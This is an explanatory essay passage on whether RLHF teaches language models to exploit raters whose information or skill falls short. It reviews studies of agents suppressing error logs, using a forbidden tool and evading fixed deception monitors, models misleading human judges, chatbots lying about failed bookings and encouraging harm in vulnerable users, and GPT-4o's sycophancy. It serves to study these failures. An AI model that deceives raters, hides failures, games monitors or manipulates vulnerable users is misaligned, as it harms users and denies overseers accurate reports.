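However, greater suspicion can cause its own problem, overjustification. In another setting, the CUDA installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 point. The rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, so she values it at −4.4. She prefers an attempt with full logging, which is worth −2.5 on average. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that usually fails, just to show her that it isn't hiding anything.

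These are tiny simulated environments with artificial raters, designed to isolate the effect. They show how an agent could learn to hide errors with no skill beyond adding a few characters to a command.

### Correcting for what the rater believes

Lang and colleagues propose that developers consider the rater's beliefs when interpreting ratings. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If developers know the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat her approval as evidence that she values grasping, and reward that. Ordinary RLHF would reward whatever the hand was actually doing.

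In the simulations, modelling the rater's beliefs found the truly best behaviour in three of the four reported settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted.

This ambiguity is the main limit of the remedy. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to suppress errors, so the ratings can't show how much the rater values each case separately. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding with errors suppressed would fit every rating, and an agent that maximised it would suppress errors. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the reward functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. More ratings of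 the same kind wouldn't help, because they wouldn't distinguish the two cases either.

Developers would also have to know what raters believe, which differs from person to person. Where the ratings leave no ambiguity, small mistakes about a rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in inferring her values. But the mathematics assumes that she assigns a probability to every possible history of the environment, which nobody does when reading a log of several thousand lines.

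Lang and Forré try to make the assumptions more realistic. Their rater thinks in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, and has a belief about how strongly each feature is present. Developers can now use a more flexible model of these beliefs instead of an exact one, provided that it can represent every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and that the ratings then leave no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

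### Letting the rater see more

It may be simpler to narrow the information gap, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Emmons suggested giving raters tools to inspect what an agent did on a computer or the internet. Developers would have to pay for the tools, and raters would need time to use them.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated version of this on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In one task, the models answered questions by searching for information, but they could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, they used it less than 1% of the time. After training that rewarded only the final result, all three models used it at least 99.7% of the time. They had found a shortcut that the reward didn't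 penalise, without becoming cleverer than anyone.

The researchers then trained a second model, the monitor, to read the full record of each agent's actions and report any deception. A third model, the verifier, checked these reports, and the agent lost reward for any deception the verifier confirmed. Use of the forbidden tool fell to practically zero. It stayed there when a monitor with 3 billion parameters watched an agent with 8 billion, so the monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent.

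This result supports the view that much exploitation comes from what the evaluator can't see, but visibility was not enough on its own. When the monitor could read the full record but did not learn during training, the agents still used the forbidden tool between 25% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. Li and colleagues found that agents could get around fixed monitors with more elaborate excuses or careful wording, and training then reinforced whatever had worked. The small monitor also did not supervise the biggest agent alone, because the verifier was as large as that agent. As in the bluffing example, the method works only if the expected penalty is larger than what the agent gains by deceiving.

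A full record also can't help a rater who doesn't understand it. In Lang and Forré's example, a rater can read every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture but may not be competent to tell whether it is correct. Emmons suspects that similar mathematics could describe this kind of failure too. He compares it to a chess program that searches ten times as many positions as its opponent, and so in effect has information about the game that the opponent lacks, although the board is visible to both. He told Filan that this comparison was part of the motivation for the 2024 paper, but that the paper doesn't make it precise.

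## Do today's models exploit their raters?

Tiny simulations and examples with invented numbers can show that an incentive exists, but not whether ordinary training leads language models to act on it with real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) is the best-known attempt to find out. Earlier researchers had often told models to deceive people or trained them on bad behaviour. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether misleading answers would emerge from a standard setup not designed to produce them.

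They chose two tasks with known answers. The first used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). The model had to choose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The second used APPS, a collection of hard programming problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, an average of 34 per problem.

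The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about QuALITY passages and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They didn't have enough human ratings for programming, so they imitated a human rater by rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with 2.4 easy tests on average. The rule matched the judges' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the judges matched one another (0.63).

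Human judges then rated answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes per answer and could see the passage. For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts.

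| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward model, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

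The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't simply become lazy. The trained reading model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. Before training, it might start by defending one answer and end up defending the other. The programs became harder to read, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the judge's first test.

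When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy rose, and the number of wrong answers the judges approved increased far less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

### A reading test without the reading

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on this experiment. They reran the training for the reading task and found that each resulting model gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues had started from already answered B 88.5% of the time.

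They found two faults in the code that could explain this. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story, so it could judge whether an argument sounded right but not whether it was true. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of the story, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question.

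They then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model argue before it chose an answer. The reward again rose during training, but this time accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. In Wen and colleagues' version, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

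That is strong evidence against the original reading result, but it does not show that the reward hacking was "entirely due" to the missing text, as Chandna and colleagues claim in their summary. When they put the two faults back and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but reward hacking, which they defined as the reward rising while accuracy falls, did not return. The newer model or the new prompts may also have prevented it. Their definition is also strict. It excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays flat, although Wen and colleagues reported something very similar for human approval.

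The re-examination has other limits. Chandna and colleagues retrained in only one of the three settings. They also recruited no human judges, so they measured whether the model exploited its reward model, not whether it fooled people. They argue that exploiting the reward model is an important precondition for fooling people. In the programming task, they found that the software cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not test whether fixing this would change the result.

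Wen and colleagues replied that the missing text was part of the design. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long article, so withholding the story from the reward model imitated realistic supervision. They also said that common training software shortens texts and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones.

The first half of this reply is reasonable, since plenty of real raters approve reports without reading the sources. But the paper presented its setup as standard practice and did not mention that the reward model lacked the story. The reply is weaker on why the model in training should also lack the story. Raters' failure to read the source can explain why bad arguments get rewarded, but a model that can't read the source cannot learn the right answer, however good its raters are.

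### Was the model more skilled than its judges?

On the reading task, the model clearly didn't understand the stories better than the judges did. It answered about half of the two-option questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Training put it in much the same position as the model in the bluffing example, except that it couldn't admit failure, so training could improve almost nothing but its arguments.

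The judges had the 3,700-word story but only three minutes, and an ordinary reader would need about a quarter of an hour to read it. So the model exploited missing information during training, and its arguments then worked on people who had the information but couldn't use most of it. The model needed some skill, because its earlier, clumsier arguments fooled fewer people. But the skill was in writing a consistent paragraph, which most of the judges could presumably have done too.

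The programming result is more reliable, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the judges could run the code. It also has a simple explanation that doesn't require the model to be more able than the judges. Training rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the judges wrote easy tests too. But the training used no human ratings, so the result shows what happens when developers reward a rule that resembles hurried human checking. A reward model trained on real human verdicts about programs might have learned other things that the judges cared about.

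The corrected rerun supports a point from the earlier arithmetic, that exploiting raters has less advantage over answering honestly when the model's honest answers improve. Once the model could find the right answer, giving that answer earned reward. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that the model often fails and raters can't easily check. Developers who push their models towards harder work will keep encountering such tasks.

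### Simulated users with a weakness

Carroll's doubts about the Wen experiment did not extend to the wider problem. Two years earlier he had co-led Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, who studied what happens when the reward comes from the people using a chatbot. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the training reinforced the best-rated sixteenth and discouraged the worst-rated sixteenth. The conversations came from four kinds of situation:

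- In the therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and liked to hear encouragement.
- In the booking conversations, users asked for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software always returned an error that they could not see.
- In the advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and had a good experience if they did.
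- In the political conversations, users wanted the chatbot to agree with them.

The model behaved well in nearly all cases at the start, but within a few rounds of training it had learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. It began to encourage drug use and stealing, leave out the risks of harmful choices, and agree with extreme political views. In the booking conversations, it often claimed a failed booking had succeeded. It had the same kind of incentive to hide a failure that Lang and colleagues derived for incomplete logs.

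In these first runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the therapy users vulnerable. The model received background notes on each user, which described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give the others appropriate advice.

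The model could also pick out vulnerable users from subtler clues. In one variation, half the users were vulnerable, and their notes differed from the other users' notes only in favourite colour. The model learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue. In another variation, the notes and opening messages were the same for everyone, so the model had to work out from the conversation who was vulnerable. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

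Targeting makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of a hundred conversations would include two of them on average, and quite possibly none. Most of the trained models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language barely changed, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as before training. Some remedies had side effects. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often tried to talk users out of booking at all.

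None of this required a model more capable than its raters. In three of the four situations, the simulated user was the same 8-billion-parameter model being trained. In the advice conversations it was GPT-4o-mini, because the researchers found that the smaller model did not simulate users realistically enough. They also found harmful behaviour after training Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the smallest of which is a quarter of the size of the usual simulated user.

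But the comparison of sizes is weak evidence about real people, because the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into their instructions. A model that plays a gullible patient and rewards bad advice isn't necessarily fooled by it. The simulations can't show how many real users would reward such behaviour, whether their clicks would reveal it clearly enough to affect training, or how harmful the result would be. The researchers assumed the 2% figure rather than estimating it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, including the software that never makes a booking and the harmful choices that turn out well. They had no real users, partly because testing such a chatbot on them could be unethical, and they cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support. The re-examination has since weakened that support.

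Still, the experiment shows that optimising for approval can teach a model to treat a small group differently if its members reward harmful answers and the model can recognise them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The clearest case from a deployed product is GPT-4o's sycophancy. Earlier studies of chatbots left it unclear how much of their sycophancy came from reinforcement learning and how much from pretraining. The GPT-4o case is more informative on that point because OpenAI changed the training and the behaviour changed with it.

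OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, it made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

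Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which compare the ratings and usage of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model said that this one "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI released the model because it gave more weight to the evaluations and A/B tests than to the testers' impressions.

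The company watched the model in use for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April something was clearly wrong. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the old version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback.

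*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Flattery can be pleasant at first and become irritating or harmful with repetition, but a thumbs-up records only the first impression. The A/B tests had much the same weakness as the new reward, since both relied on users' immediate reactions.

OpenAI is explaining its own mistake, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so it can't prove that user ratings alone made the model sycophantic. But it is good evidence that a model can please its raters while getting worse by its developer's standard, without any sudden gain in ability. It also shows that a developer can correct such a fault, at least when people can recognise it by reading a few conversations.

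### Why users and annotators reward different things

An annotator usually rates answers to someone else's question, and the model has no information about who that annotator will be, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory may also have information from earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues point out that training on their feedback can therefore find tricks that work on a particular kind of person. The difference shrinks when annotators talk to the model themselves, because they give it some of the same clues.

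Employers can also select and train annotators. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35, dropping those whose accuracy was too low and especially those who blindly agreed with the model. Nobody screens chatbot users this way. Annotators also have written guidelines, and they have much less reason than the person who asked to care whether an answer about that person's marriage is comforting.

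Users do have one advantage as raters, which is that the product is supposed to serve them. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators' guidelines can reflect researchers' priorities more than those of ordinary users. An annotator may mark down warmth as needless when a lonely person wanted it. So a difference between users' and annotators' ratings doesn't by itself show that the users are wrong.

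The GPT-4o episode gives the critique only limited support, because the strongest evidence from deployment concerns clicks from users, while the critique is usually about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but they doubt that the Wen experiment shows how often optimising for annotators' feedback does the same.

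### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Han and colleagues at Meta built a reward model to predict which messages users of the company's chatbot would mark with a heart. Users did this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers used the reward model, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They then compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each.

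| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages, but it came from real users. Most of the change was a more cheerful tone, and the biggest gains were in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, because people tend to give hearts when a pleasant conversation ends. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking to it.

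The goodbyes are an obvious case of over-optimisation, since presumably few people wanted the chatbot to leave. The cheerful tone is harder to judge. Users gave the answers more hearts, but a separate reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, scored them as less helpful. The experiment doesn't show whether users gave hearts to worse information because it sounded friendly, which would mean the training exploited them, or valued the friendliness for itself and got what they wanted.

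*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at approval for answers that may harm the user. Researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own moral judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Examples include a chatbot confirming an elaborate theory of persecution, or writing a user's romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges.

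Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with the greater risk.

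This study observed ratings but did not train a model on them, so it can't show that thumbs-up ratings made Claude behave this way. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and some users may have had good reasons to want someone else to decide. Still, the study suggests that a developer who rewarded those ratings without any correction would risk making such conversations more common.

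### How large the gaps were

The judges' catch rates in the Wen experiment give a rough measure of the gap. Solving the bluffing example's formula for $g$, the model's lead over the rater, gives

$$g = \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of wrong answers approved}}{\text{share of wrong answers caught}}\right)$$

On the reading task, training raised $g$ from −0.36 to 0.62 with the task-specific reward model and from −0.13 to 0.86 with the general one. In programming, $g$ rose from −0.87 to −0.08, so the judges still caught slightly more than half of the wrong programs. These figures include the effects of short deadlines and unread passages, so they probably overstate the difference in skill, and even the largest is less than one point.

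In Williams and colleagues' main runs, the trained model was no larger than the models that simulated its users. In the booking conversations, it could exploit users because it had information they lacked. In the therapy conversations, users were instructed to like encouragement and rewarded it, so the model did not have to outwit them.

People without any special expertise could see GPT-4o's flattery once they looked for it, and anyone could see Meta's repeated goodbyes. The developers could correct both behaviours because their own evaluation was better than the reward signal. The conversations with Claude are harder to classify because some users recognised the problem only after sending messages that Claude had drafted. They expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me", but by then any thumbs-up would already have been recorded.

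## Is the gap between models and raters widening?

Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind modern RLHF, used a graph in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* to explain why raters should fall behind. AI progress lets models do harder tasks, but it doesn't raise the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate. Models therefore eventually pass that level, and Leike expects RLHF to start failing around that point. The argument doesn't require a capability jump, because slow progress would also get models there.

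Leike expects judging to be easier than doing in most fields, so he doesn't think raters' limit is especially low. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he said people were "not actually weak supervisors" yet, because hired raters could usually tell whether an answer from ChatGPT or Claude was good. But the experiments in that talk used GPT-4-class models, which are now several generations old.

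On Leike's graph, trouble starts when developers move to harder tasks. They could avoid it by using RLHF only on easier ones, but that wouldn't help if newer models' errors on those tasks also became harder to spot.

### What a test would have to measure

To test whether the gap is widening, researchers would have to show raters outputs with known faults from successive generations of models and record what share they caught. The raters' expertise, instructions and time per item would have to stay the same. Because a rater could catch every fault by rejecting everything, the researchers would also need to record how often raters rejected sound outputs.

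Leike describes a way to create known flaws in answers to realistic tasks. Researchers take a real answer, plant a flaw in it, and randomly show each rater either the original or the flawed version. They don't need to know how good the original was, because the altered version is almost certainly worse. An audience member objected that raters might learn to recognise the tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to prevent. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than the errors that training on approval would favour.

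If raters caught 70% of the flaws in one generation's outputs and 50% in the next, $g$, the model's lead over the rater, would have risen by about 0.85 under the formula from the bluffing example.

A general capability index, such as the one published by the research organisation Epoch AI, can't replace such a trial, because it measures only the models. A model could rise on the index by making fewer errors, by hiding its errors better, or both, and these have opposite effects on raters. A high rank doesn't guarantee good ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, including the two at the top of the index.

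### Persuasion

A model that exploits raters has to convince them, so the gap depends partly on how persuasive the model is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI model.

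The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement | AI's lead |
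|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The rises are relative to a chat about a neutral topic. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a professional canvasser.

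Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half on each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The most worrying result for RLHF is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also about as persuasive as true ones.

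However, these people were not raters, and nobody had asked or paid them to find errors. The AI's lead over other persuaders also doesn't measure its lead over someone looking for its errors. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for elections but not much for RLHF, where the rater records a verdict straight away.

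The experiments ran over only seven months, so they don't measure a trend by themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average and could not match professional debaters. Models have therefore probably become more persuasive, but the studies are too different to show by how much. There is no comparable evidence that listeners have become better at resisting persuasion by models.

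### Days of work and minutes of checking

Models are also producing larger pieces of work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would take, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at 50% reliability at about 110 minutes. In January, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's at roughly five hours. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

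The longest estimates are the least certain. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. It has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

In the experiments on human judges, raters got far less time, from 45 seconds for a school-level maths solution to ten minutes for a program. A 40-hour task is 240 times the longest of these limits. Researchers chose the limits, and developers rarely publish how long their paid annotators spend on an item.

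The ratio of 240 doesn't measure the gap, because a task that takes a week to do may take a minute to check. METR's figures also come mainly from software tasks, many of which a program can score. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation, since AI ability varies greatly between types of task. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the need for mechanical scoring makes benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks. He points to OpenAI's data on its own research work, where the horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

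If Naam is right, the horizons have grown fastest on the tasks that least need human raters, so they are weak evidence about the tasks the critique concerns. They do show that developers can now ask for much larger pieces of work, which take longer to read in full.

### More code for each reviewer

Code review provides better evidence of what happens when output grows faster than the time available to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their pull requests, which are code changes submitted for colleagues to review. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

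| | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment. The figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, while the number without one rose to about four times.

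This can widen the gap even if reviewers are no less skilled than before. Suppose a reviewer who reads closely enough to comment spots a certain kind of fault 80% of the time, and nobody else spots it. People would then have caught about 31% of such faults at first and 17% by the end, which raises $g$ by about 0.8. The example ignores the AI reviewers, which may have caught some of the rest.

But the code did not obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no clear sign that AI-authored changes needed more bug fixes in the following two weeks. This counts against the simple story that tired reviewers approved bad code. The AI may have written better code, or the automated reviews and tests may have caught bad code.

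He and colleagues are cautious about this result, because the AI label may be applied more often to safer changes and their measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Reverts are also limited as evidence about exploitation. Somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change, so the most convincing errors would be the last to appear in the figures.

The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and its reviewers' verdicts were not used as training rewards. It shows that reviewers gave each item less attention under pressure, which could also happen to raters.

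Raters with little time are likely to rely on appearances. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual errors. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that polish in academic writing is no longer evidence of effort, because AI lets any author produce competent prose on demand. His paper is a proposal about peer review and reports no measurements. If he is right, reviewers who rely on polish will become worse at detecting bad papers even if they review exactly as they did before.

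### What could narrow the gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight demand, which is how much oversight AI research needs, from oversight capacity, which is the ability to provide it. Demand rises when AI systems do research faster than people, because they produce more code and experiments to check. Capacity may fall if companies employ fewer human researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

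But automation can free people from routine work and give them more time for checking. AI systems leave logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. More capable systems may make fewer errors, which would reduce the need for checking.

Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. It can be large even when the capability gap is small, for instance if a company has excellent reviewers but too few of them. They propose that companies track how many AI-generated outputs turn out to have defects, broken down by how much review each output received. That would come close to the missing measurement, though it would omit defects that nobody found. Their paper proposes metrics but does not report a series of results.

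Developers can narrow the capability gap by hiring experts as raters. This works well until the experts miss the model's errors too. Leike points out that developers will eventually run out of better-qualified people to hire.

Giving raters more time also helps, but it takes a lot of labor. At ten minutes each, the 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT's ranking stage would take one person 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and at a full working day each, nearly 150 years. Developers could reserve long reviews for a small sample, but the reward model would have far fewer examples to learn from.

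Shorter answers might save some of that time. They might also make raters harder to overwhelm, since the AI in the persuasion experiments lost its advantage when it had to write like a person. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether shorter answers help people spot false claims.

Automatic checks also help, and some tasks have results that anyone can verify. Leike gives the example of chess, where you can see who won without understanding the strategy. In such cases, the gap in understanding can grow indefinitely without corrupting the reward, as long as winning is what the developer wants. AI help for raters might extend this advantage to tasks that are harder to check.

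### The evidence by domain

Nobody appears to have published measurements, in any domain, of how accurately comparable raters judge successive generations of models. We therefore have to infer the answer from separate pieces of evidence, and it differs between domains.

Models are improving quickly in **mathematics and programming with good tests**, but a widening gap does little harm there while the tests supply the reward. The gap still matters for qualities the tests don't measure, such as whether a person can follow the work. Leike describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers rewarded a model only for solving school-level maths problems correctly. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The experiment directly measured declining rater accuracy, but only within one training run, as in Wen and colleagues'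 study. The decline occurred without any reward for pleasing people.

A widening gap is plausible in code review without a complete set of tests, because the study of 802 developers found that each change received less human attention. But the revert rate stayed flat, so it is too early to say that more serious faults are getting through.

Open-ended research gives the best evidence that people are keeping up. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they judge code, data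 and scientific writing better than AI does. One of them doubted that a similar advantage in knowing which ideas deserve attention would last long. These judges are all specialists working in their own field. Their rejections show that the models often fail to convince them, but not how many errors the specialists miss in the work they accept.

The gap seems most likely to be widening in **political argument and other persuasive writing**. Models now outperform the best human persuaders that researchers have tested against them, and audiences barely notice the models' false claims. It is not known how many of these claims trained raters would catch if they had time to check and were paid to find them.

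The evidence on **everyday chatbot answers** is limited and mostly old. Leike's remark that hired raters could usually judge such answers was an informal assessment. The GPT-4o episode is weak evidence on whether faults are becoming harder to see, because the model's flattery was easy to recognise.

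## Why might an AI-assisted rater keep up with the model?

Most evidence on whether raters are falling behind is about people working with little help, but raters can use AI. If each model helps people check the next one, raters' ability to detect faults could rise along with models' ability to hide them. Fast progress would then not necessarily widen the gap.

Christiano has done much to develop this reply, and he accepts a good deal of the critique it answers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that there is probably no reward function that people would be happy to have an arbitrarily smart AI optimise as hard as possible. He is most optimistic about training in which the reward "gets smarter in parallel with the agent being trained".

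*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an Atari-playing agent trained against a frozen reward model. The reward model's score kept rising while the agent's real game score plummeted. Fresh feedback can close such loopholes in the reward model only if raters notice them, so tasks that raters can't judge require better raters as well as fresh feedback.

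### Building a better rater out of the model

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, in which a person works with several copies of the model in training:

1. The person splits a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
3. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
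4. The person uses copies of the improved model to tackle harder questions.

One of the paper's test tasks shows how this builds up. A shuffle $\sigma$ moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model has to work out where an item that starts at position $x$ ends up after many repetitions. Doing $2k$ shuffles is the same as doing $k$ shuffles twice:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^{k}(\sigma^{k}(x))$$

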